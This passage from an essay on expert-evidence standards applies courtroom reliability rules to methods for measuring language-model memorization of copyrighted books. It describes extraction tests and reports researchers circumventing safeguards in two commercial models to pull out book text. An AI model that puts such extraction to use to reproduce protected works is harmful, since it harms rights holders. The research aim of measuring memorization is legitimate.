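Two later cases completed the Daubert standard. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult whose exposure had been far smaller, and he had smoked. The Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion when only the expert's own assurance connects them.

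In Daubert, the Supreme Court told judges to evaluate an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone. In Joiner, it made that division much less strict. This matters for research on language models because an expert may measure Pythia 12B flawlessly and still have no basis for an opinion about GPT-4. The Court also held in Joiner that appeals courts should overturn rulings on whether to admit expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can disagree about the same technique and both rulings can stand.

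*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony beyond scientists. A tire blew out on a minivan and a passenger died. The family's expert, tire failure analyst Dennis Carlson, looked for four physical signs that the tire had been driven underinflated or overloaded. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. He inspected the tire by eye and by touch. The tire was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and he found some of the signs but judged them too slight to count. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It accepted that experience can qualify an expert, but required an expert to be as intellectually rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work.

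So an engineer who examines a model can't avoid scrutiny by calling the work a craft rather than a science. Carlson's main difficulty was that nobody else could tell when a sign was too slight to count. A researcher who claims that a chart of a model's internal activity shows a stored passage would face the same difficulty.

### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the substance of these cases. Under the version in force since December 1, 2023, the party that offers the expert must show the court that four things are more likely than not:

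- The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The last item used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, as the marked-up text from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows. The new wording applies the requirement to the opinion itself. If an expert runs a test carefully but claims more than it supports, the judge can now cite the rule to limit the claim.

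Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the responsible committee, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the amendment took six years of work. It drew more than 500 public comments, according to the committee's explanation on Open Casebook. The burden of proof already existed, but the committee spelled it out because many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements "as questions of weight rather than admissibility" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

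Admissibility is the judge's decision about whether the jury may hear the evidence. Weight is how much the jury, or a judge sitting without one, believes it. Suppose an expert says a model has memorized a novel because it gives the novel's passages unusually high probability. If the expert never checked what probability the model gives comparable passages it cannot have seen, the opinion may lack sufficient data, and the judge should keep it out. If the expert checked two hundred such passages and the other side would have preferred four hundred, the objection normally concerns weight, and the opposing lawyer can raise it in cross-examination. Before 2023, some judges would have left both objections to the jury.

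The party offering an expert has to prove that the opinion is reliable, but not that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both be admissible. A court that lets an expert testify has not found that the model contains anything, though journalists may well report that it has.

In its official note to the 2023 amendment, the committee says that judges should, where possible, obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate, and that forensic experts who use subjective methods should not claim absolute certainty. A further proposal would write the same burden of proof into Rule 104(a), which governs admissibility generally. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) invites comments on it until February 15, 2027.

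### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

Rule 707, a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence, has stalled. The committee published a first version in August 2025. That version, as quoted by Law360, would let a court admit machine-generated evidence offered "without an expert witness" only if the evidence met the standards of Rule 702. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted to require an expert in every case, and others saw no problem yet that needed a rule.

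On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not send it out for new comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. In September the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the evidence committee, listed it as still under consideration. An October symposium was due to discuss whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which campaigns for corporate defendants. The committee met in Boston on October 15, and Brinsa (2026) describes its opening panel on deepfakes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As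 of early December, Rule 707 had not taken effect and showed no sign of doing so soon.

It would make little difference to an expert who uses an interpretability tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules states that Rule 702 already covers AI that a testifying expert uses to reach a conclusion. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, reads the existing rules the same way in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He sees a gap in how the rules cover ordinary witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

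Rule 707 could matter if a party tried to submit machine output without an expert. According to Law360, the committee's example of such output is a program's analysis of whether two works are substantially similar in a copyright case. If a paralegal ran the program and submitted the score, the rule would apply, and the revised draft would still ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. The rule probably wouldn't apply to a printout of lyrics that Claude produced, because the draft covers only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it, and the lyrics are the thing in dispute rather than an opinion about it.

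The draft's explanatory note is not binding, but it is still worth reading. It advises judges that when no one can explain how a system reached its result, they should find in most cases that the party has not shown the result to be reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who describes how the system was trained and validation studies that show a low error rate. The note also tells judges to consider whether the process has been validated in conditions like those of the case, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Under this approach, an examiner of model weights could testify without a full theory of how models store text if they could show how often their method is wrong.

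### Experts in England and Germany

English civil courts have no real equivalent of a Daubert hearing. Judges exclude evidence that is irrelevant or comes from someone without real expertise, but otherwise they tend to hear the expert and then decide how much to believe, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did with the testimony about Stable Diffusion's weights. A judge without a jury decides copyright cases, so there are no lay jurors to protect from bad science. Each side normally chooses and pays its own expert, but it needs the court's permission to use one, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The judge can order the opposing experts to meet and write down where they agree and disagree, or can make the parties share one expert.

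A court can properly weigh expert evidence only if the other side raises its objections while the expert can still answer them. In *Griffiths v. TUI* (2023), a holidaymaker sued a travel company over a stomach illness and relied on a microbiologist's report. The company did not cross-examine the microbiologist and attacked the report only in its closing arguments. The UK Supreme Court held that this made the trial unfair. A developer who thinks a memorization test lacks proper controls should therefore put that to the expert in cross-examination.

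Criminal courts in England are stricter. Singh and Devi cite procedural rules that require expert evidence to be reliable enough to admit, and a 2023 statutory code that requires proof that forensic methods are valid. More recently, a UK judge told expert witnesses to be open about their own use of AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

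In a German civil case the court appoints the expert, sets the questions and supervises the work. The parties can object to an expert who seems biased and ask questions about the report at a hearing. A party may also hire its own expert, but German courts treat that expert's report as part of the party's argument rather than as independent expert evidence. If the report contradicts the court's expert on a point that matters, the judges must still address the contradiction.

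German judges evaluate all the evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them. They must be certain enough to silence doubt for practical purposes, though not to exclude it completely, which is a stricter standard than the American "more likely than not". If an expert's report is inadequate, the court usually orders a supplement or appoints a second expert. This makes the choice of expert and the wording of the questions unusually important for a songwriter or a developer. An expert asked whether the lyrics are "stored as a file" will give a different answer from one asked whether anyone can extract them from the weights.

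### What went wrong in forensic science

American judges admitted some forensic methods for decades without asking for evidence that they worked. In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, published a report on the problem, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It reviewed methods for deciding whether a mark or sample from a crime scene came from a particular source, including DNA analysis, fingerprints, firearm marks and bite marks.

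The advisers distinguished foundational validity, or validity in principle, from validity as applied. A method is foundationally valid if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured accuracy that suits the intended use. It is valid as applied if the examiner in the case was capable of using it properly, did so, and did not claim more than the studies support. The advisers tied these two kinds of validity to the last two requirements of Rule 702. A foundationally valid method can still be invalid as applied, for example when a laboratory uses it on a sample that is too degraded.

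For methods that depend on human judgment, the advisers wanted "black-box" studies. Researchers give many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, then count the wrong answers without considering how the examiners reached them. Some examiners had been telling juries that their method had an error rate of zero, which even a perfect score can't prove. Someone who errs 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without a mistake, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The advisers therefore reported how high the error rate could plausibly be. For fingerprints, which they considered valid in principle, false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

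Bite-mark analysis did far worse. It assumes that human teeth are distinctive and that skin records their pattern accurately, and the advisers found no adequate support for either assumption. In one study, experienced examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries, and all of them agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say that the injury was a human bite mark at all. The advisers concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from scientifically valid and saw little prospect of making it so. Earlier that year, Virginia had released Keith Harward after 33 years in prison. Dentists had matched his teeth to bites on a victim, and DNA evidence later cleared him.

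Bite-mark analysis had practitioners, certification and a literature, so it could appear to meet the Frye standard and even several of the Daubert factors. But its error rate had not been measured, and the advisers said bluntly that experience and good professional practice cannot make up for that. An examiner with thirty years of casework may never have learned which of those cases were mistakes.

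The US Department of Justice rejected much of this. In a 2021 statement, it objected that the report recognized only one kind of study as proof of validity, and that a study's average error rate need not apply to a particular examiner or case. The second objection is fair, but it is a reason for more testing under realistic conditions, and many courts kept admitting the methods without such testing. The objection is also weaker for language models, because researchers can train one model on a text and another without it, and so can know the right answer, which a crime laboratory seldom does.

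### TrueAllele and programs that the other side cannot inspect

Courts have already had to judge evidence from a program whose code the developer keeps secret. TrueAllele, sold by the American company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that contain material from several people. The laboratory's measurements show a pattern of peaks, but the peaks of different contributors overlap and some go missing. The program tries a huge number of possible combinations of genetic profiles and scores how well each would explain the pattern. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

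$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The odds of guilt also depend on the rest of the evidence, so they are not necessarily a million to one. No analyst could redo the calculation by hand, so the defense has to trust the program, test it, or read its code.

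The 2016 advisers thought that such programs were promising, but that the evidence supported their use only on mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. They wanted more studies by people other than the developers. In a New York murder case that year, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for a DNA sample, while a rival program, STRmix, linked the sample to the defendant, Nick Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own work.

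The leading rulings on access to TrueAllele's code conflict, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) recount in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to give the defense the code, reasoning that patents, articles and validation studies already explained the method well enough. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure, noting that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before the court and had a financial interest in the result. Both courts worked under Frye-type standards. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings over TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

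*Pickett* has the better argument, as the example of a similar program called FST shows. A federal court ordered the release of FST's code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out some of the less informative DNA data. Its documentation didn't reveal this omission, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. Cen and colleagues conclude more generally that a published method describes a class of possible programs, and the one that produced the evidence may have a flaw that the description doesn't mention.

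Still, anyone who can run TrueAllele can check it without reading its code, by giving it DNA mixtures from known people and counting its mistakes. The 2016 advisers would have tested it this way. The other side in a case can do the same with a secret tool that measures memorization, provided they can run it on texts they choose.

The precedent is less direct when the secret program is the language model itself. TrueAllele produced the opinion that the jury heard, but the model in a copyright case is what the experts examine, so it is more like the tire in *Kumho* than the expert who examined it. The model's owner is also usually the defendant rather than an outside supplier. If only that company can inspect the model's internals, and it testifies that it found no stored text, its evidence has the weakness that troubled the judges in *Pickett*, even if the measuring tool is public and sound.

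## Measuring whether the model reproduces the text

The most direct evidence that a model has stored a text is that the model reproduces it. Researchers also use reproduction to test methods that look inside a model. If they claim to have found the components that store a page of a novel, they can alter those components and check whether the model becomes less likely to produce the page. Errors in measuring reproduction therefore make these tests unreliable too. Reproduction can also be measured with a known error rate.

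### Greedy, probabilistic and near-verbatim extraction

In the usual test, researchers take a 100-token passage from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50 tokens, and compare its continuation with the other 50. In greedy extraction, the model picks the most likely token at each step, and researchers count a success if the continuation matches exactly. This takes little compute, and developers use it in the reports they publish with new models, but it gives only a yes or no for each passage.

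Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability $p$ that the model produces the true ending, which is the product of the probabilities of the ending's fifty tokens. Software can compute $p$ without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and recording each token's probability.

In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $p$ is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the token probabilities in a 50-token passage must have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87. Even if the model were certain of 47 tokens, the probabilities of the other three would need a geometric mean of at least 0.1.

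The calculation needs the model's token probabilities. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to a chatbot typically don't provide them, so an outside expert has to sample the output many times. In *Copyright Detective*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 attempts per model to obtain the first 300 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For one version of Kimi K2, the similarity to the original ranged from 0 to a perfect 1, so an expert who had asked only once could have reported either result.

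Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations $v$ that are close enough to the true ending $y$:

$$P_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v\,:\,d(v,\,y)\,\le\,5} P(v \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $d$ is the number of token edits that separate the two texts. The sum has too many terms to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a fifty-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in two tokens or fewer. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 needs about 100,000 runs per passage. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search that keeps twenty candidates at a time, then add up the probabilities of the near matches it finds. This takes about as much compute as twenty runs. The search can miss variants, so the total is a lower bound. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* whose exact wording had a probability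 of 0.1431, the total was at least 0.716.

The choice of method changes the answer a good deal. The same researchers tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, and found these extraction rates:

| Method | Exact match only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Articles written after the model's training data ended gave reproduction rates close to zero. Two opposing experts using different methods could test the same model on the same passages and one could report a rate four times as high as the other's, without either making a mistake. Both should choose their method before they see any results.

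The gap between exact and near-verbatim extraction can also grow with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages extractable only with edits rose from 76 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 1,606 in the largest. Many of the edits are trivial. In one case the near matches had a combined probability of 0.777, and a space after a dash kept the passage from counting as an exact match.

### Matches that prove nothing

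A model can output a training text without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia articles and asked it to repeat them. The model repeated the opening exactly for 70.1% of articles in its training data and 70.6% of articles written after the training data ended. This is clearly not a serious test of memorization, but someone who ran it only on training data could report a 70% extraction rate.

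Cooper and colleagues found the same problem in a published method. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and co-authors had proposed that a model has memorized a sentence if some prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. A computer searches for the prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. One of Schwarzschild's test sentences was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. Using a slightly relaxed version of the procedure, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce this 17-token line. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words from the remark. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

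### The matched comparison, step by step

The remedy is to run the same test on texts that the model cannot have memorized. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a statistical procedure:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the way of scoring a passage. The score is normally the probability of the true ending.
2. Collect matched controls. They should come from the same kind of source as the passage in dispute (the candidate) and have the same format and length, but date from after the model's training.
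3. Score every control in exactly the way planned for the candidate.
4. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, and use the control scores to set the threshold that gives it.
5. Score the candidate, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. With $N$ controls, the candidate's p-value is

$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N + 1}$$

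Suppose an expert has 999 controls, and three of them score at least as high as the candidate. The p-value is then $(1+3)/(999+1) = 0.004$. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the candidate itself. If the candidate were another passage that the model had never seen, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it would be in the top four four times in a thousand.

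An expert who accepts a 1% false positive rate would set the threshold at the tenth-highest control score, and this candidate would pass. At a 0.1% rate, the candidate would have to beat every control, and it would fail. With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1000, so an expert who wants to claim a smaller error rate needs more controls.

A p-value of 0.004 means that a comparable unseen passage would score at least this high 0.4% of the time. Reading it as a 0.4% chance that the model hasn't memorized the passage is the same mistake that lawyers make with DNA likelihood ratios.

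The calculation is easy, and most of the argument in court will be about the controls. Song lyrics repeat their choruses, so a model can predict the second chorus from the first even if it has never seen the song. Controls taken from news articles would therefore make almost any lyric look memorized. Sometimes good controls don't exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, and the old ones are almost certainly in every large model's training data. An expert could use recent mysteries by other writers, but could claim only that the Holmes story is more predictable to the model than recent mysteries in general. Unknowingly using a control that was in the training data does less harm, because it can only raise the threshold.

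The guarantee also covers only one passage at a time, so an expert who tests a whole catalog needs a further correction. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the weights.

Judges will see tools that skip these steps. Zhang and colleagues describe *Copyright Detective* as a forensic system that should produce valid legal evidence. Its main test prompts a model and scores how closely the output resembles the original, but their description mentions no matched controls. A high score therefore comes with no false-positive rate, and a lawyer could fairly ask how the tool scores a book published too recently for the model to have been trained on it.

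### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper and colleagues tested their procedure on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt was fifty tokens long, and the model first had to generate only the next ten tokens, with greedy decoding. It completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. It also completed 1.84% of the controls, which sets a false-positive floor, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was no better than the model's performance on text it had never seen.

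When the test used fifty-token endings, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the control passages. The 0.04% came from a single control passage, whose text turned out to be in the training data. The model completes far fewer passages in this test than with shorter endings, but the results are much better evidence that it has stored the text.

Using probabilities instead of greedy output gave the same result. A ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a fifty-token ending needed only 0.0000089. With false positives held to about 0.1% and subtracted, 2.64% of the fifty-token endings counted as memorized, but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

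These results support a convention the field had already adopted. In a September 2026 note, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper gives the accepted minimum for claiming extraction as fifty tokens, or about 37 words. Each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have gone differently, so coincidence soon becomes an implausible explanation.

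The convention sets how long a match must be to count as proof of memorization, and copyright law has no equivalent threshold. A shorter passage can infringe even if it is too short to show by itself that the model memorized it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, experts could not get Llama to produce a match longer than fifty words, but a match of that length would already meet the convention, so the evidence was consistent with Llama having memorized a few short passages.

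Nor does length replace the controls. The model that repeated Wikipedia openings on request was producing fifty tokens at a time.

### Four books and their authors' later books

A claimant usually cares about one book rather than a sample of Wikipedia. For this, Cooper and colleagues compared four books that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 with newer books by the same authors, published after the training data ended. They slid a 100-token window along each book and computed the probability of the last fifty tokens given the first fifty. The highest score in the newer book became the threshold for the older one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

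| Book in the training data | Newer book as control | Share above the threshold | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | Almost none (a single window) | Not reported |

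The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. They are this small because each is a product of fifty token probabilities. A probability of $10^{-21}$ is equivalent to an average of about 38% per token, and no window of the authors' own unseen prose had a higher average.

They also show why the controls have to match the kind of text being tested. The threshold for Wikipedia was about sixteen orders of magnitude higher than the strictest one for these books. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models, but a gap is expected, since encyclopedia articles contain far more stock phrases than novels. An expert who applied the Wikipedia threshold to a novel would miss most of what the model had memorized, while applying a novel's threshold to Wikipedia would count many merely predictable passages as memorized.

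The book test has weaknesses that the Wikipedia test doesn't. It gives no false-positive rate, because the threshold is the highest score in one other book, and a different book might have contained a more predictable sentence. The researchers also had to clean the controls, because *Sunrise on the Reaping* quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" several times and the model has memorized the poem. They removed only passages that they could trace to older sources on the web, using an AI tool to help search and a person to check each step. That is reasonable, but every removal can lower the threshold and so increase the share of the older book that counts as memorized, which is why the other side in a lawsuit should get the list of removals.

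If one badly chosen control had produced the result, multiplying the threshold by 100,000 should have eliminated it. The last column of the table shows that most of the result remained for all three memorized books.

### What 100,000 queries would yield

Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 10^{-21}$, reaching a 95% chance takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

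Cooper and colleagues take 100,000 queries as a realistic budget. With that many queries, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% with up to five edits per passage, although it has memorized 68.5% of the book. They suggest keeping the term "extractable memorization" for passages that beat the controls and are almost certain to appear within a stated budget, through sampling or another decoding method that needs similar resources.

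This distinction corresponds to the legal one between what the weights encode and what a user can readily obtain. A claimant who argues that the weights are a copy even if they are hard to read would cite the 68.5%. Under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt, the relevant figure is at most the 18.7%, and probably less, because the budget allows 100,000 attempts at each passage and the user must already have the fifty tokens that come before it.

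### Completing text that was not in the training data

All of this assumes that a model reproduces a long, unusual passage because it saw the passage in training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested that assumption by training models from scratch. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. It completed 151,598 fifty-token passages exactly when given the first half of each. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40% of them.

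The researchers searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-duplicate of every one. When they deleted any training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share that survived fell to about 1%. What remained tended to be patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which the model had composed original prose that happened to match. The original figure therefore gives a defendant less support than it seems to for arguing that a model could recite a novel without having been trained on it.

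A model can reproduce a text without having trained on an exact copy of it. Researchers showed this with texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, replacing tokens at random in some and flipping letters between upper and lower case in others. After a little further training on the damaged copies alone, models could reproduce the originals. Even a model with half a billion weights reproduced one of the texts when half the tokens had been replaced. A developer therefore can't rebut an extraction result by searching its training data for exact matches and finding none.

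Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate counts as training data, because the model was trained on the content. On their definition, a text is unseen only if nothing within a chosen number of edits of it was in the data. They object that the 2025 experiment treated passages as unseen when close copies were still in the data. This is right about the 40%, but a little unfair to Liu's team, who found the near-duplicates themselves and described such passages as members of the training set in all but name. The Roman numerals are not a problem either, since a matched comparison would use other unseen sequences of numerals as controls, and the model would complete those too. The completions in the experiment were also only 25 tokens long, half the conventional minimum.

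Extraction shows that the model stored some version of a text, but not that the developer copied the claimant's own edition or website. This hardly matters for a novel that exists in one form, but it could matter for song lyrics or agency news stories, which many sites publish with small differences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, in which many of the memorized documents were software licenses and other boilerplate. Extracting one of these would show very little about where it came from.

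### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The most public argument about these standards concerns the paper that reports the Murakami experiment cited by Authors Alliance. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further training, then prompted them with plot summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not part of that training. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words, and conclude that the weights store copies of the books. Cooper published the September note because prospective plaintiffs had begun asking whether they could cite the paper in court.

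Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction but objects to the 85–90% coverage figure. To get that figure, the researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 outputs from a summary of each excerpt. They then marked every run of five or more words in the book that also appeared in any output, and pooled the marks. The outputs for one book came to roughly 100 times the book's length. Under this rule, a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table" counts as memorized, and if it occurs six times in the novel, one output containing it marks all six occurrences. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found reported coverage of 20% to 51% but no run longer than twenty words.

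The prompts may also have leaked the text. The summaries kept the characters' names, the events and the order of the sentences. The researchers discarded any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but a capable model can rebuild a sentence from words scattered through a summary. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, a late night and a marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh," which would count as memorized text.

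The right controls could have measured both effects. Cooper wanted the whole procedure run on books published after the models' training, but the paper has no such test. The researchers did run an experiment in which they further trained the models on computer-generated stories instead of real novels. GPT-4o then scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the researchers treated as close to no extraction. Cooper points out that this is inconsistent with the main results, where the same score would mean that a fifth of the book had been extracted.

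A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes tests that address some of these points. Under the five-word rule, two unrelated books share on average 0.90% of their words. The average was 11.10% between a book and the outputs for an unrelated book. In the main experiments, it was 35.24% for models further trained on the same author's other books and 48.54% for those trained on a different author. The revision also reports almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.09) between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the length of the longest match.

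These additions help, but they don't answer the objection about leaks. An unrelated book shares no names or events with the summary in the prompt, so comparing against it cannot show how much a relevant summary reveals. The correlations are for the longest match in each excerpt, while Cooper's complaint is about short matches. Neither control uses a book that the models could not have been trained on.

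The revision's most useful addition is a breakdown of the covered words by run length, which largely supports Cooper. In the experiments with a different author, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than fifty. Multiplying the 5.6% by the average coverage suggests that roughly 3% of a typical book came out in runs well above the length the field's convention requires.

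Some books were far above the average, however. In GPT-4o's output, verbatim runs of more than fifty words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. No summary could supply that much exact wording. Llama 3.1 405B, tested before Meta had trained it to act as a chatbot, produced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. The paper is therefore good evidence for a plaintiff who owns the copyright to *Coraline*, but most of the other authors should not cite its headline figure.

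Cooper also disputes that the outputs could replace the books. The fragments come out of order and mixed with other text, and someone needs the original book to write the summaries and put the pieces in order. Cooper estimates the cost of the GPT-4o experiments alone at about $11,500.

Cooper wrote or co-wrote most of the research that defines the standards in this dispute, and an opposing lawyer would surely point this out, as the defense did with TrueAllele's developer. Unlike that developer, Cooper and colleagues have published their code, which anyone with an open-weight model can run.

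### Books from commercial models

Researchers have also recovered long texts from commercial models without any further training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied at most a sentence or two from the start of a book and then asked the model to continue. They counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book, which is a much stricter rule than the fifty-token convention. Their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

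| Model | Share of the book | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, which weakens any claim that ordinary users could obtain the book from those two. The models can't be ranked from the table, because the researchers used different settings for each model and picked the ones that worked best. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter.

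*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Claude also produced nearly all of two public-domain books and George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States. But most runs on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Small percentages can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced is about 3,700 words.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening. One book is too few to estimate an error rate, though it is implausible that a model would reproduce a block of 6,000 words by chance. The models also failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3, so this failure doesn't show that a book is new to the model.

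Tests on commercial models can be hard to repeat because companies withdraw old versions. By late November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. An opposing expert who wants to repeat a test like this may need a court order to get access to the old version, whereas anyone who has downloaded Llama can keep it.

GPT-4.1's attempt to reproduce *A Game of Thrones* scored zero. The model wrote its own version of the opening, in which the young knight Ser Waymar fights the Others in the snow. This version had the right characters and roughly the right events, but hardly any of George R. R. Martin's sentences. Like Llama's imitation of *Sandman Slim*, this output is not evidence that the weights hold the book's wording.

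## Looking for the text inside the model

GPT-4.1's version of the snow scene was an easy case, because anyone can compare it with *A Game of Thrones* and see that the sentences differ. Suppose instead that a model completes a forty-word sentence exactly. The claimant argues that the model was reciting, or drawing on wording it had memorized. The developer replies that the sentence was predictable, and that the model was composing it from general patterns of English and matched the original by chance. Matched controls can show how improbable such a match is, but good controls don't always exist. If recitation leaves a recognizable trace in a model's internal activity, an examiner who has the weights could look for that instead.

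Mechanistic methods might also show where in a model the wording is stored. The Munich judges found copies in OpenAI's models without requiring such evidence, so a claimant with a good extraction result can do without it. It could matter more before a judge who has been told, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith was, that the weights hold no copies.

Researchers have worked on both problems for several years, mostly with small models. They have learned a fair amount about how models recite text, but much less about where any particular sentence is stored.

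### Swapping activations

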